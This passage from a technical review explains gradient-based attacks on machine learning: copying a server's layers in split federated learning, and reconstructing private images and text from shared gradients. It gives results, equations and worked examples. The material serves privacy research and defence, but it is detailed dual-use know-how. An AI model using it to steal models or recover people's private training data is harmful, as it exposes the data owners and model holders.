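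They also took away the attacker's images and queried the target with random Gaussian noise:

- On MNIST, a copy of the convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries. With output queries alone it learned nothing until 10,000 queries, and then reached 71%.
- On CIFAR-10, a copy of the convolutional network reached 50% after 10 gradient queries and 11% after 10,000 output queries.

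Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the attacker who relied on outputs learned almost nothing about the CIFAR-10 network. This may be because a classifier produces similar outputs for different noise images, while its gradient still reflects its weights. A copy with 50% accuracy isn't worth stealing, but gradients clearly help an attacker who has no suitable images more than one who does.

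Jagielski and colleagues tried the same combined loss and measured fidelity. On Fashion-MNIST, adding the gradient term raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%. The absolute gain is small, but it removes nearly a third of the disagreements. They call these experiments preliminary and did not scale them up.

### Gradients without predictions

In all of those experiments, the attacker also saw the target's predictions. In the split federated learning that Li and colleagues attacked, the server hides its predictions and returns only gradients. The attacker is a client who wants to copy the server's layers. Each query consists of an activation (the output of the client's last layer) and a label.

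The main target was a VGG-11 classifier for CIFAR-10 with 91.89% accuracy. The server held the last 2, 5 or 8 of its 11 layers. For gradient matching, which Li and colleagues call GM-ME (ME stands for model extraction), the attacker minimises

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(S(C(x)),\ y) - \nabla_x L(V(C(x)),\ y)\big\|_2^2$$

$C$ is the client's half of the model, $V$ is the server's half, and $S$ is the attacker's copy of $V$. The server returns the gradient only at the cut layer, but the client knows $C$ and can backpropagate through it to get the gradient with respect to the image $x$.

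The attacker also chooses the label $y$, and sends each image with many different labels, because the gradient of the loss almost vanishes when the model is confident and correct. If the attacker labels a picture of a cat as a truck, the loss is large and the gradient usually is too.

Li and colleagues compared GM-ME with four other attacks. In all five, the attacker keeps the client's half and trains a new server half from random starting weights.

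- In Craft-ME, the attacker starts from random noise and uses the server's gradients to alter it until the target assigns it a chosen label with low loss. The copy then trains on many such inputs.
- In GAN-ME, the attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into inputs of this kind.
- In Train-ME, the attacker has some of the real training data and trains the copy on it in the ordinary way, with no gradient queries.
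- In SoftTrain-ME, the attacker does the same but also compares the gradients for different labels, to estimate which wrong labels are nearly right.

The table gives the copy's percentage accuracy when the server holds 2, 5 and 8 layers. The server is stable when it is only fine-tuning a finished model, so its parameters hardly change.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Stable server (2 / 5 / 8) | Server still training (2 / 5 / 8) |
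|---|---|---|---|
| GM-ME | CIFAR-100 images | 92.0 / 80.3 / 12.5 | 53.1 / 12.1 / 10.9 |
| Craft-ME | Random noise | 91.6 / 83.5 / 35.5 | 86.0 / 35.6 / 15.3 |
| GAN-ME | Random noise | 91.9 / 84.9 / 18.8 | 86.0 / 40.0 / 17.5 |
| Train-ME | Real training examples | 92.1 / 90.8 / 70.3 | 90.6 / 89.9 / 78.6 |
| SoftTrain-ME | Real training examples | 92.0 / 90.5 / 71.3 | 90.3 / 87.0 / 56.8 |

With two layers to recover and a stable server, gradient matching produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.87% of test images, the highest fidelity of the five attacks. Fidelity fell to 84.33% with five layers, and with eight the copy did little better than guessing.

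The choice of query images also matters. Gradient matching worked better when the attacker used CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different classes, than when the attacker used MNIST digits or SVHN's photographs of house numbers.

Gradient matching fails at different depths for different targets. On CIFAR-100, the copy reached 68.4% accuracy with three server layers, 57.87% with four and 1.28% with five, compared with 68.64% for the target. But on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, the copy still reached 91.86% with five server layers, compared with 93.82% for the target. Craft-ME and GAN-ME reached only about 60% in the same setting. Li and colleagues count each block of MobileNetV2 as one layer, which gives it about 20 layers, so five layers are a smaller share of MobileNetV2 than of VGG-11, which has 11.

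### Why matching fails on deep targets

Blocking predictions hides less than it seems to, although Li and colleagues say the exact approach can't go beyond a single layer without them, because an attacker needs predictions to recover the signs.

Suppose a two-class model gives class A a probability of 80%. If the client claims that the label is A, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −0.2 times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If the client claims that it is B, the loss gradient is 0.8 times that same gradient. The second reply is four times as long as the first and points the opposite way, so the client can calculate the 80% from the two replies. With more classes, the gradients for all the labels sum to zero when each is weighted by its label's probability. A client who tries every label on one input could therefore usually work out the prediction, as long as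 the server's half doesn't change between tries.

Gradient matching seems to fail at eight layers because of the search. Li and colleagues report that the copy fails to converge on the matching loss when there are many layers to recover. A shortage of information probably isn't the cause, because they also ran older attacks that rely on predictions, and with CIFAR-100 images and enough queries these produced very accurate copies even when the server held many layers.

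ReLUs may be part of the reason. Within a cell, the gradient of a class score depends on the weights but not on the biases. A small change to a bias moves a boundary, but the gradient at a given input changes only if the boundary crosses that input. Matching these gradients therefore provides plenty of information about the slopes inside each cell but hardly any about where the boundaries should be. (The gradient of the loss does depend on the biases, but only indirectly, through the predicted probabilities.) A term that compares predictions, like the one in Milli and colleagues' loss, responds to the biases directly.

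The search is also slow, because it needs second derivatives. With eight server layers, Li and colleagues took about 5,500 seconds to train the copy by gradient matching and about 310 seconds using Train-ME on the same machine.

### The wrong architecture or a moving target

The attacker can compute the matching loss for a copy of any architecture, but minimising it doesn't always give a good copy. Li and colleagues tried four modest changes to the copy of a five-layer server half, with a stable server and 10,000 gradient queries:

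| Copy of the server's half | GM-ME accuracy | Craft-ME accuracy | Train-ME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 65.8% | 76.7% | 90.8% |
| One more fully connected layer | 11.4% | 75.1% | 90.3% |
| One fewer fully connected layer | 18.0% | 77.9% | 90.8% |
| Twice as many channels | 14.8% | 79.0% | 90.7% |
| Half as many channels | 14.4% | 74.9% | 90.1% |

A single extra layer ruined gradient matching but barely affected Craft-ME and Train-ME. An architecture mismatch did far less harm to the copies in Milli and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments differ in several ways, most obviously in that the attacker also had predictions to train on. An attacker who matches gradients alone apparently needs to know the architecture in advance, and a server has no obvious reason to disclose it to clients.

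Gradient matching also needs the target model to stay fixed. When a network trains from scratch, its gradient for the same input changes drastically from one pass through the data to the next. The attacker therefore collects gradients from different versions of the model, and no single copy can match them all. To favour the attacker, Li and colleagues started the attack at pass 160 of 200, when learning had slowed down. The attack worked best when it used only the most recent gradients. Even so, accuracy with two server layers fell from 92.0% to 53.1%, and with five it was close to guessing. For MobileNetV2, the most favourable case with a stable server, accuracy with two layers fell from 93.2% to 31.2%.

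The attack also lowered the finished model's accuracy by 2 to 3%, because the server trains on whatever the clients send, including the attacker's noise and false labels.

In Li and colleagues' results, attacks without training data reach 86% against a two-layer server half that is training from scratch, but at best 40% against a five-layer one. Their text, however, gives around 86% for five layers. The abstract's figure of over 90% accuracy with five server layers comes from attacks that use real training data.

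GAN-ME worked better than gradient matching when the server's model was changing, because its generator can adjust to the changes. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) cites a later attack, EMGAN, that also uses a generative network to extract the server's half of the model.

### What a thousand training examples are worth

With 1,000 real training examples and a stable server, Train-ME outperformed gradient matching without using any gradients. Train-ME reached 90.8% with five server layers and 70.3% with eight. Gradient matching used up to 100,000 gradient queries and reached 80.3% with five layers and 12.5% with eight.

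Most of Train-ME's success comes from the client's layers. When Li and colleagues trained a whole VGG-11 from scratch on the same 1,000 examples, it reached only 49.6% accuracy. The early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into useful features, and an attacker who already has those layers needs few examples to learn the rest. This also qualifies the gradient-matching results. The attacker whose copy reached 92% accuracy already held nine of the model's eleven layers, because only two were on the server.

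Gradients added little for an attacker who had real data. SoftTrain-ME beat Train-ME by one percentage point with eight layers and a stable server, but did slightly worse with two and five layers. Li and colleagues also tried adding the matching loss directly to ordinary training, and report that it could even make the results worse. Milli and colleagues and Jagielski and colleagues both found that a gradient term helps, but their copies learned from the target's predictions. Here the copy learned from the true labels, which conflict with the target's gradients wherever the target is wrong.

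Gradient matching is most useful to a client that has no real training data but knows the server's architecture, when the server is stable and holds only a few layers. The server can defend against it by holding more layers, but that leaves the client with fewer, which makes it easier for the server to reconstruct the client's images from the activations. Li and colleagues consider such splits impractical for this reason and suggest regularising the client's part of the model instead.

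### Recovering parameters and data together

In *UnSplit* (2021), Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek make the server the attacker. This honest-but-curious server tries to recover both the client's layers and the client's private inputs, knowing only the architecture of those layers. It does this by matching activations rather than gradients. It guesses the inputs and the parameters, runs the guessed inputs through the guessed layers, and alternately adjusts the inputs and the parameters until the output matches the activations that the client sent.

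Matching activations leaves the same kind of ambiguity as matching gradients when both the model and the data are unknown. If the client's layer computes $wx$ and sends 6, the server can't distinguish $w = 2$ and $x = 3$ from $w = 3$ and $x = 2$. More examples don't remove the ambiguity, because doubling every input and halving the weight gives the same outputs. The server has to rely on assumptions about real inputs, for example that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values.

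### Extraction from explanations since then

Later attacks also copy models from their explanations, but few match raw gradients. *SoK* surveys the literature up to August 2026 and covers 13 studies of extraction. Several train the copy to reproduce both the target's predictions and its explanations. This is the same idea as Milli and colleagues' loss, with a processed explanation map in place of the gradient.

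Experiments with one of these attacks, DTMEA, isolate the effect of explanations fairly well, because they compare training on predictions alone with training on predictions and explanations in otherwise the same design. Explanations improved the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains may be small on the first two datasets because they are easier, so the attacker could already learn most of what there was to learn from predictions. A similar attack, EGSteal, targets networks that classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules. In one case it raised fidelity by 11.59 percentage points over an attack that used only predictions.

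Other attacks use explanations to create queries. In MEGEX, gradients guide a generator that produces the queries. In AUTOLYCUS, explanations show the attacker which features to change in the next query. AUTOLYCUS does well on some simple models of tabular data, but *SoK* reports that its pixel-by-pixel explanations were not informative enough to copy image classifiers. Some processed gradient maps that helped MEGEX on easier datasets also helped less on CIFAR-10. *SoK* concludes that an explanation's usefulness depends on how much of the signal the attacker needs remains after processing.

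Nobody seems to have extended the early results to large models. The image classifiers that *SoK* names in the extraction studies are LeNet-5, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, all designed in 2016 or earlier, and the other studies copy models for tabular and graph data. None of the 13 studies copies a language model. Li and colleagues tried ImageNet, with MobileNetV2 as the target, but only with Train-ME. Even with just two server layers to recover, the copy was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the target.

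## Can training data be recovered by matching parameter gradients?

A server in federated learning already has the model, so it only has to search for the data to recover it. With a small network and a single image, it can recover the image almost perfectly from the parameter gradient. With deeper networks or larger batches, the recovered images are much worse. To improve them, researchers have added knowledge of what real images look like and replaced parts of the search with algebra.

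### The original attack

According to Zhu and Blaschko, Wang and colleagues were the first to match gradients, as one component of a system that generates images. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that gradient matching works by itself. For the candidate label, they start with a random score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities, which the search can adjust smoothly. They ran the search for 1,200 rounds on images from MNIST, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of face photographs. The results were nearly identical to the originals, with a few stray pixels.

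It is a little unclear which network produced these results. Zhu and colleagues name ResNet-56, modified to use sigmoids and no strides (a stride makes a convolution skip positions). *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) attributes the results to a four-layer convolutional network and says the original paper gives no tangible results for deeper ones.

Updating all the candidate images in a batch together was too slow, so Zhu and colleagues updated one image per round, in turn. The attack worked for batches of up to eight images and for resolutions up to 64 by 64 pixels.

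Zhu and colleagues scored each recovered image by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between its pixels and the original's. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the error was below 0.03 on all four datasets. Many later papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

An MSE of 0.03 is about 15 dB, 0.01 is 20 dB, and 0.0001 is 40 dB. Zhu and Blaschko find that people can't see errors of about 0.0001 or less. A reconstruction can score 12 dB without recovering any detail. If an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a flat picture in its average colour has an MSE of 0.0625, which is 12 dB.

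Geiping and colleagues tested the original approach, which minimises Euclidean distance with the optimiser L-BFGS, on the first 100 validation images of CIFAR-10. They gave it 16 attempts per image because it often fails from a bad starting point. The table compares its average PSNR with that of their own attack.

| Network | Weights | Original approach | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
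| Small network from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* | Random | 46.25 dB | 18.00 dB |
| Same network | Trained | 13.24 dB | 18.08 dB |
| 20-layer ResNet | Random | 10.29 dB | 19.83 dB |
| Same ResNet | Trained | 6.90 dB | 13.95 dB |

Zhu and colleagues' original attack reconstructs images very accurately on the small, smooth, untrained network they designed it for. On a trained ResNet, its reconstructions may be less accurate than an image of one uniform colour. Geiping and colleagues' attack is far less precise on the small network but still produces recognisable images on the ResNet.

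### Reading the label from the last layer

The original search fails partly because it often settles on the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) found in *iDLG* that the attacker doesn't need to search for the label.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first class is correct. Under cross-entropy loss, the derivative for each logit is the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. The derivatives are therefore −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the correct class's derivative is negative. The attacker doesn't see these derivatives directly, but each row of the last layer's weight gradient is the layer's input multiplied by one of them. If that input comes from a ReLU or a sigmoid, it contains no negative numbers, so the row with negative entries belongs to the correct class.

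Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen ran both attacks 1,000 times on a small untrained network, LeNet. The original search found the correct label in 89.9% of runs on MNIST, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on LFW, and reading the sign found it every time. Knowing the label also made the search for the image easier. For one face, it took 90 rounds instead of 200 to reach the same quality.

The sign rule holds for any network trained with cross-entropy loss, at any stage of training, but it requires the gradient of a single example.

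### Smooth images and what a trained network remembers

Many noisy images can have nearly the same gradient as the private image, and a prior steers the search away from them. Geiping and colleagues added total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore low for smooth images and high for noisy ones. They also switched to Adam and replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance.

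The total variation prior mattered least. On a trained ResNet-18, the full attack averaged 20.12 dB over ten CIFAR-10 images. Without the prior, it averaged 19.96 dB, a difference well within the standard error, so the prior can't have supplied much of the reconstructed images. With L-BFGS instead of Adam, the attack averaged only 5.13 dB.

The trained network can act as a prior even if no one adds one. Geiping and colleagues recovered single ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152, and some details shifted towards what is typical of the class. A recovered capercaillie, for example, had bluer feathers than the real one. Those details seem to have come from the network's training set rather than the private image. Objects also moved around the frame, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Leakage varied greatly between photographs. Two photographs of tench, a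 freshwater fish, leaked a lot of information, while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing usable.

Objects shift position in the reconstructed images because a convolutional network responds in much the same way wherever an object is. To address this, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, ran several searches from different random starts, aligned and averaged the resulting images, and penalised each search for differing from the average. This penalty uses no outside knowledge about images, since every search matches the same gradient. Their other terms, which do use such knowledge, were total variation, a penalty on large pixel values, and statistics that the network's normalisation layers had stored during training.

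With these additions, Yin and colleagues report recovering individual ImageNet photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels, from ResNet-50 gradients averaged over batches of 8 to 48 images. Earlier attacks on ImageNet had struggled with batches of more than one image.

### Why averaging makes recovery harder

The gradient gives the attacker one equation per parameter, however many examples the client used. But the number of unknown pixel values grows with the batch, from 3,072 for one CIFAR image to 24,576 for eight.

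The gradients of different examples can also cancel out when averaged. Suppose the model is again $f(x) = 2x$, and the correct answer is 5 for two examples, $x = 3$ and $x = 1$. Their gradients are 3 and −3, which average to 0. Two examples at $x = 2.5$ also give an average of 0, as do two at $x = 0$. In fact, a curve of pairs matches this average, whereas only two inputs matched the gradient of a single example.

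In Geiping and colleagues' experiments with an untrained convolutional network, the average PSNR for a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images was 16.49 dB. When they tried a batch of 100 CIFAR-100 images on a 32-layer ResNet, most of the recovered images were unrecognisable, but the object was still easy to make out in the best five. This unevenness surprised them. It may arise partly because examples with larger errors contribute more to the average gradient, so an image that the model gets badly wrong can dominate that gradient. A client can't assume that its image will be among the unrecognisable ones.

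Averaging gradients over a batch obscures labels less than images. Suppose one image in a batch of eight shows an owl, and the network gives "owl" a probability of 10%. That image contributes −0.9 to the owl derivative. Each of the other seven contributes the probability that the network assigns to "owl" for that image, which is usually close to zero when there are 1,000 classes, so the average tends to stay negative. For a batch of $K$ images, Yin and colleagues find the most negative entry in each class's part of the last layer's gradient, then choose the $K$ classes with the lowest values.

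This method assumes that no two images in the batch share a class. Yin and colleagues say this generally holds when a random batch is much smaller than the number of classes, but it usually fails for their largest batches. With 1,000 equally common classes, about 3% of random batches of eight images contain a repeated class, compared with about 68% of batches of 48. Classes probably repeat even more often in a real client's photos, because most people take many pictures of the same few things.

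### Solving for the image layer by layer

The attacker can sometimes avoid the search. Dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient recovers the input of a fully connected layer, but image classifiers usually begin with convolutions. Zhu and Blaschko's R-GAP extends the algebra to convolutional networks by working backwards from the output:

1. From the last layer's weights and gradient, calculate the output and the error signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.
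2. Write down two sets of linear equations for the layer's input. One set says that the input must produce the observed weight gradient. The other says that the input, multiplied by the known weights, must produce the layer's known output.
3. Solve them for the input, which is also the output of the layer before.
4. Undo that earlier layer's activation function, work out its error signal, and repeat until the input is the image itself.

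This only works if each layer supplies enough equations. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 unknown values. A first layer with 12 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels and moving two pixels at a time, has 900 weights and 3,072 outputs, which give up to 3,972 equations. With six filters, the layer has 450 weights and 1,536 outputs, which give at most 1,986 equations, too few to determine the image.

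Adding parameters to later layers doesn't make up for having too few near the input. Zhu and Blaschko conclude that a network's architecture matters more than its number of parameters, and their experiments show this for both gradient matching and R-GAP. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) also attributes part of the leakage to architecture.

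The next table gives the MSE of R-GAP and of the original search, which received the correct label. All the networks had random weights. A leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, so its input can be recovered from its output.

| Network | Search | R-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network with leaky ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Same, with fewer channels in the second layer | 0.053 | 1.4 |
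| LeNet with sigmoids | 0.000000037 | 0.00011 |
| LeNet with leaky ReLUs | 0.052 | 0.00000000015 |

R-GAP is orders of magnitude faster than the search and doesn't get stuck in a bad solution. However, its errors carry over from one layer to the next, and sigmoids amplify them. R-GAP also fails when a layer has too few equations of its own. The search did much better in that case because it matches all the layers at once and can use constraints that R-GAP doesn't. Combining the two can help. On LeNet with sigmoids, starting the search from R-GAP's answer gave a visually perfect image in 8% of the usual number of rounds.

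In step 4, the attacker loses an equation whenever an ordinary ReLU outputs zero, because they can't tell which negative number went in. R-CONV avoids this problem because it needs only the slope of the ReLU, which the attacker can tell from whether the output is positive. With the slopes, the attacker can pass the error signal back through the ReLU. Each weight in the convolutional layer then gives a linear equation for the layer's input, because the weight's gradient is the sum, over all positions, of the error signal times the input that the weight multiplies there. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) extends R-CONV to larger images and small batches.

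These gradient equations can be enough to recover an image without the outputs. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels per colour channel, and 64 filters of 5 by 5 give 1,600 equations for each channel. Eltaras and colleagues say that in some layers an attack can succeed with fewer than 5% of the constraints that earlier researchers considered necessary. Large images are harder because they have many more pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 per channel, and 64 filters of 7 by 7 give only 3,136 equations.

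### Unmixing a batch

R-GAP handles only one image. With a batch, a fully connected layer's gradients are blends of the inputs, which the attacker has to separate. The Cocktail Party Attack treats this like separating individual voices recorded by several microphones in a noisy room. It searches for the unmixing that makes the resulting signals as independent as possible.

Bouros and Liavas use the blends to restrict Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. The weight gradient gives a linear subspace that contains every input in the batch. Dividing by the bias gradients gives a slightly smaller, affine subspace, because the shares in each blend must then add up to 1. The "soft" versions of their attack penalize a candidate image for leaving the subspace, while the "hard" versions keep it inside. The hard affine version can describe sixteen CIFAR images with 15 coefficients each, or 240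 in total, instead of 49,152 pixel values.

Algebra gives the subspace, but the search must still find the private images within it. Bouros and Liavas tested this on a trained network with three fully connected layers and leaky ReLUs. They scored the results with LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network's internal features (lower is better).

| Attack | CIFAR-10, batch of 16 / 64 / 256 | Tiny-ImageNet, batch of 16 / 64 / 256 |
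|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 0.153 / 0.481 / 0.599 | 0.115 / 0.329 / 0.556 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.163 / 0.305 / 0.580 | 0.156 / 0.229 / 0.394 |
| Soft linear | 0.107 / 0.263 / 0.585 | 0.030 / 0.068 / 0.355 |
| Soft affine | 0.087 / 0.139 / 0.581 | 0.054 / 0.067 / 0.331 |

The subspaces help a great deal at moderate batch sizes, but at 256 CIFAR images all four attacks do about equally badly. The advantage also depends on how many neurons are active. With ordinary ReLUs on Tiny-ImageNet, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to determine its subspace. The soft affine version then scored 0.563 on a batch of 64, compared with 0.230 for the Cocktail Party Attack.

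Two candidates sometimes converge on the same image, which leaves another image unrecovered. Searching for more images than the batch contains reduces this problem. For 16 CIFAR-10 images on the network with ordinary ReLUs, searching for 32 improved the soft affine score from 0.161 to 0.034. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because Bouros and Liavas kept only the best 16 reconstructions. They argue that an attacker could usually discard the bad ones by looking at them.

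Few image classifiers start with a fully connected layer. In a convolutional network, this method recovers only the embeddings, the features that enter the first fully connected layer, and the attacker still has to reconstruct the images from them. On VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, Bouros and Liavas measured the cosine similarity between recovered and true embeddings, where 1 is perfect. With a batch of 256 and unknown labels, the Cocktail Party Attack reached 0.919 and the best subspace version 0.658. When the attacker knew the labels, the hard linear version rose to 0.957.

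Other attacks recover whole batches exactly. Bouros and Liavas describe two, SPEAR and SPEAR++, which use the zeros that ReLUs produce to identify the correct way to separate the inputs. Both require layers of suitable sizes and activations with enough zeros.

### What a generative prior supplies

Some attacks use a generative model as a much stronger prior than smoothness. The model turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the attacker searches over those numbers instead of the pixels. This makes the search easier, but it can only return images the model can produce. The attacker also needs a model trained on data similar to the client's.

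*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into images step by step, to clean up the images recovered by an existing attack. The attacker first runs that attack on public photographs to get pairs of damaged and original images, then trains the model on these pairs to repair the kind of damage the attack causes. The main experiment used 106,008 pairs and blended the diffusion model's output with that of an ordinary denoising network. The underlying attack was the Cocktail Party Attack on a pre-trained VGG-16, with ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

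They prefer DreamSim, another learned distance between images, which is tuned to match human judgements of similarity. Lower scores are better for both DreamSim and LPIPS.

| Batch size | Attack | PSNR | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cocktail Party Attack | 12.68 dB | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 4 | With GUIDE | 15.10 dB | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 256 | Cocktail Party Attack | 12.35 dB | 0.48 | 0.60 |
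| 256 | With GUIDE | 14.78 dB | 0.54 | 0.44 |

GUIDE improves PSNR and DreamSim but makes LPIPS worse. Carletti and colleagues conclude that LPIPS is a poor measure of privacy leakage, partly because the images it favours don't look closer to the originals. They may be right, though a test with human raters would be more convincing than a comparison of examples.

Batch size has little effect on these results, which fits Bouros and Liavas's finding that the Cocktail Party Attack recovers VGG-16's embeddings almost as well from 256 images as from 16. Most of the information is probably lost afterwards, when the attacker turns the embeddings into pictures.

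In these experiments, the denoiser runs once, after the attack has finished, and its output is not checked against the observed gradient. The denoiser takes the rough picture recovered from the gradient and adds details that are likely in similar photographs. If the rough picture shows a dog of uncertain breed, the result may be a sharp photograph of the wrong breed. The experiments also favoured the prior, because both the public and the private photographs came from ImageNet. An attacker with less suitable photographs would presumably gain less from it.

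### Recovering text

Gradient descent can change a pixel's brightness by small amounts, but it can't change text this way. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are no intermediate values between one token and another.

Zhu and colleagues got around this by searching over embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that a language model first turns tokens into. The attacker can adjust these numbers smoothly, then replace each vector with the token whose vector is nearest when the search ends. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three sentences from a conference website, using BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with random weights. After 30 rounds, one sentence was recovered in full except for its capital letters. They report no score, and three sentences are too few to show how often the method works.

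The nearest token may be the wrong one, and correct tokens may end up in the wrong order. LAMP, a 2022 attack by Balunović and colleagues, adds a language model as a prior. It alternates between adjusting the vectors by gradient descent and trying rearrangements of the tokens, keeping those that match the gradient well and read like natural text. As with images, such a prior can favour a fluent sentence over the true one.

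DAGER uses the fact that tokens are discrete together with the low-rank structure of gradients in a transformer's self-attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to each other, as Bouros and Liavas explain. Each row of such a weight gradient is a linear combination of the vectors that entered the layer. Because the vocabulary is finite, an attacker can check whether each token's vector lies in the subspace spanned by these rows.

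For example, suppose each vector has three numbers and the private text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Every blend of them has the form $(a, b, 2a + b)$. A token with vector (1, 1, 0) doesn't fit, so the attacker can rule it out. A token with vector (1, 1, 3) would fit by accident, but this is rare when vectors have hundreds of numbers. If the model adds a position signal to each vector, the attacker can test combinations of token and position in the same way. The test stops working once the batch contains as many independent vectors as each vector has numbers, because the blends then fill the whole space and every token passes.

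TIGER, a more recent attack that Bouros and Liavas also describe, improves the recovered text by combining the subspaces from several transformer layers. It doesn't match the full gradient.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) makes the subspace test harder. The client freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, the gradient of the matrix next to the input has only eight rows, so it reveals at most eight directions. The vectors of a 30-token sentence can span 30 directions, so most of its real tokens would fail the test. The gradient of the other matrix contains combinations of the same vectors after the first matrix has compressed each one to eight numbers. Thirty tokens will usually span that eight-dimensional space, so every token in the vocabulary would pass. A test based on either matrix alone therefore needs a rank higher than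 the number of independent vectors in the batch.

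## Which gradient distance should be minimised?

The choice of gradient distance matters because two distances can rank the same pair of guesses in opposite orders. Every proper distance is zero when the guess's gradient equals the observed one, but a search spends nearly all its time on guesses whose gradients don't match.

### How the distances differ

Let $g$ be the observed gradient and $h$ the gradient of the attacker's guess. The three common choices are:

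- squared Euclidean distance, $\sum_i (g_i - h_i)^2$
- L1 distance, $\sum_i |g_i - h_i|$
- cosine distance, $1 - \dfrac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|}$

Here $g \cdot h$ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|g\|$ is the length of $g$.

Suppose the observed gradient is (3, 4), and two guesses have gradients (6, 8) and (3, 3). The squared Euclidean distance is 9 + 16 = 25 for (6, 8) and 1 for (3, 3). Cosine distance reverses the order, because (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4) and scores 0, while (3, 3) points in a slightly different direction and scores about 0.01.

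Squared Euclidean and L1 distance can also rank guesses differently, because squaring gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Suppose one guess is off by 1 in a single entry, and another is off by 0.4 in each of four entries. The squared Euclidean distances are 1 and 4 · 0.16 = 0.64, so the second guess is closer, but the L1 distances are 1 and 1.6, so the first is closer.

The inner product isn't a distance, but an attacker could also maximise it by itself. If the observed gradient is (3, 4), the inner product is 25 for an exact match, 50 for (6, 8) and 500 for (60, 80), so a search could keep improving its score just by making the gradient longer. The inner product is more useful for picking from a fixed list of candidates, as in one attack that uses a model's weights to select texts.

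| Score | What it ignores | Which entries dominate it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | Nothing | Those with the largest errors |
| L1 distance | Nothing | Those with the largest errors, but less strongly |
| Cosine distance | The lengths of the two gradients | The largest entries of both gradients |
| Inner product | Any part of $h$ at right angles to $g$ | The largest entries of $g$ |

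Any of these distances can also be computed for each layer separately and combined in a weighted sum. Suppose one layer's gradient is (3, 4) and another's is (300, 400), and a guess matches the large one exactly but reverses the small one to (−3, −4). The cosine distance over all four entries is about 0.0002, almost a perfect match. The cosine distances for the separate layers are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging cosine distances over layers keeps a layer with large gradients from dominating the result.

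### Why ignore the length?

Geiping and colleagues introduced cosine distance to gradient inversion because they think a gradient's length carries little information about the image. The length mostly measures how well the model already fits that image, so it shrinks as training proceeds. The direction carries more information, because the angle between the gradients of two examples determines how much a training step on one would change the prediction for the other. By matching directions, the attacker looks for an image that would change the model's predictions in much the same way as the private image.

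The two distances are closely related:

$$\|g - h\|^2 = \big(\|g\| - \|h\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|g\|\,\|h\|\, D_{\cos}(g, h)$$

Squared Euclidean distance is a penalty for the wrong length plus a penalty for the wrong direction. If both gradients have length 1, it equals twice the cosine distance.

The second term contains $\|h\|$, so a search can reduce that term without improving the direction. If the observed gradient is (3, 4) and the guess's gradient is (4, −3), the two are at right angles and their squared distance is 50. Halving the guess's gradient to (2, −1.5) lowers the squared distance to 31.25, and shrinking it to zero lowers the squared distance to 25. A Euclidean search can therefore lower the distance by moving towards images that the network already classifies confidently, regardless of what they show.

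Cosine distance also makes it easier to combine gradient matching with a prior, because it stays on the same scale throughout training. If the gradient becomes 50 times shorter, squared Euclidean distances shrink by a factor of about 2,500, while a smoothness penalty on the image stays the same size. The penalty will then outweigh the gradient term unless the attacker reduces the penalty's weight.

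But ignoring the gradient's length can discard information the attacker needs. In the earlier model $wx + b$, the private example with an input of 3 and a correct answer of 5 gave a gradient of (3, 1). If the attacker guesses the right input but an answer of 4, the error is 2 and the gradient is (6, 2), which has a cosine distance of zero from (3, 1). The attacker can recover the input from the gradient's direction, but needs its length to recover the answer.

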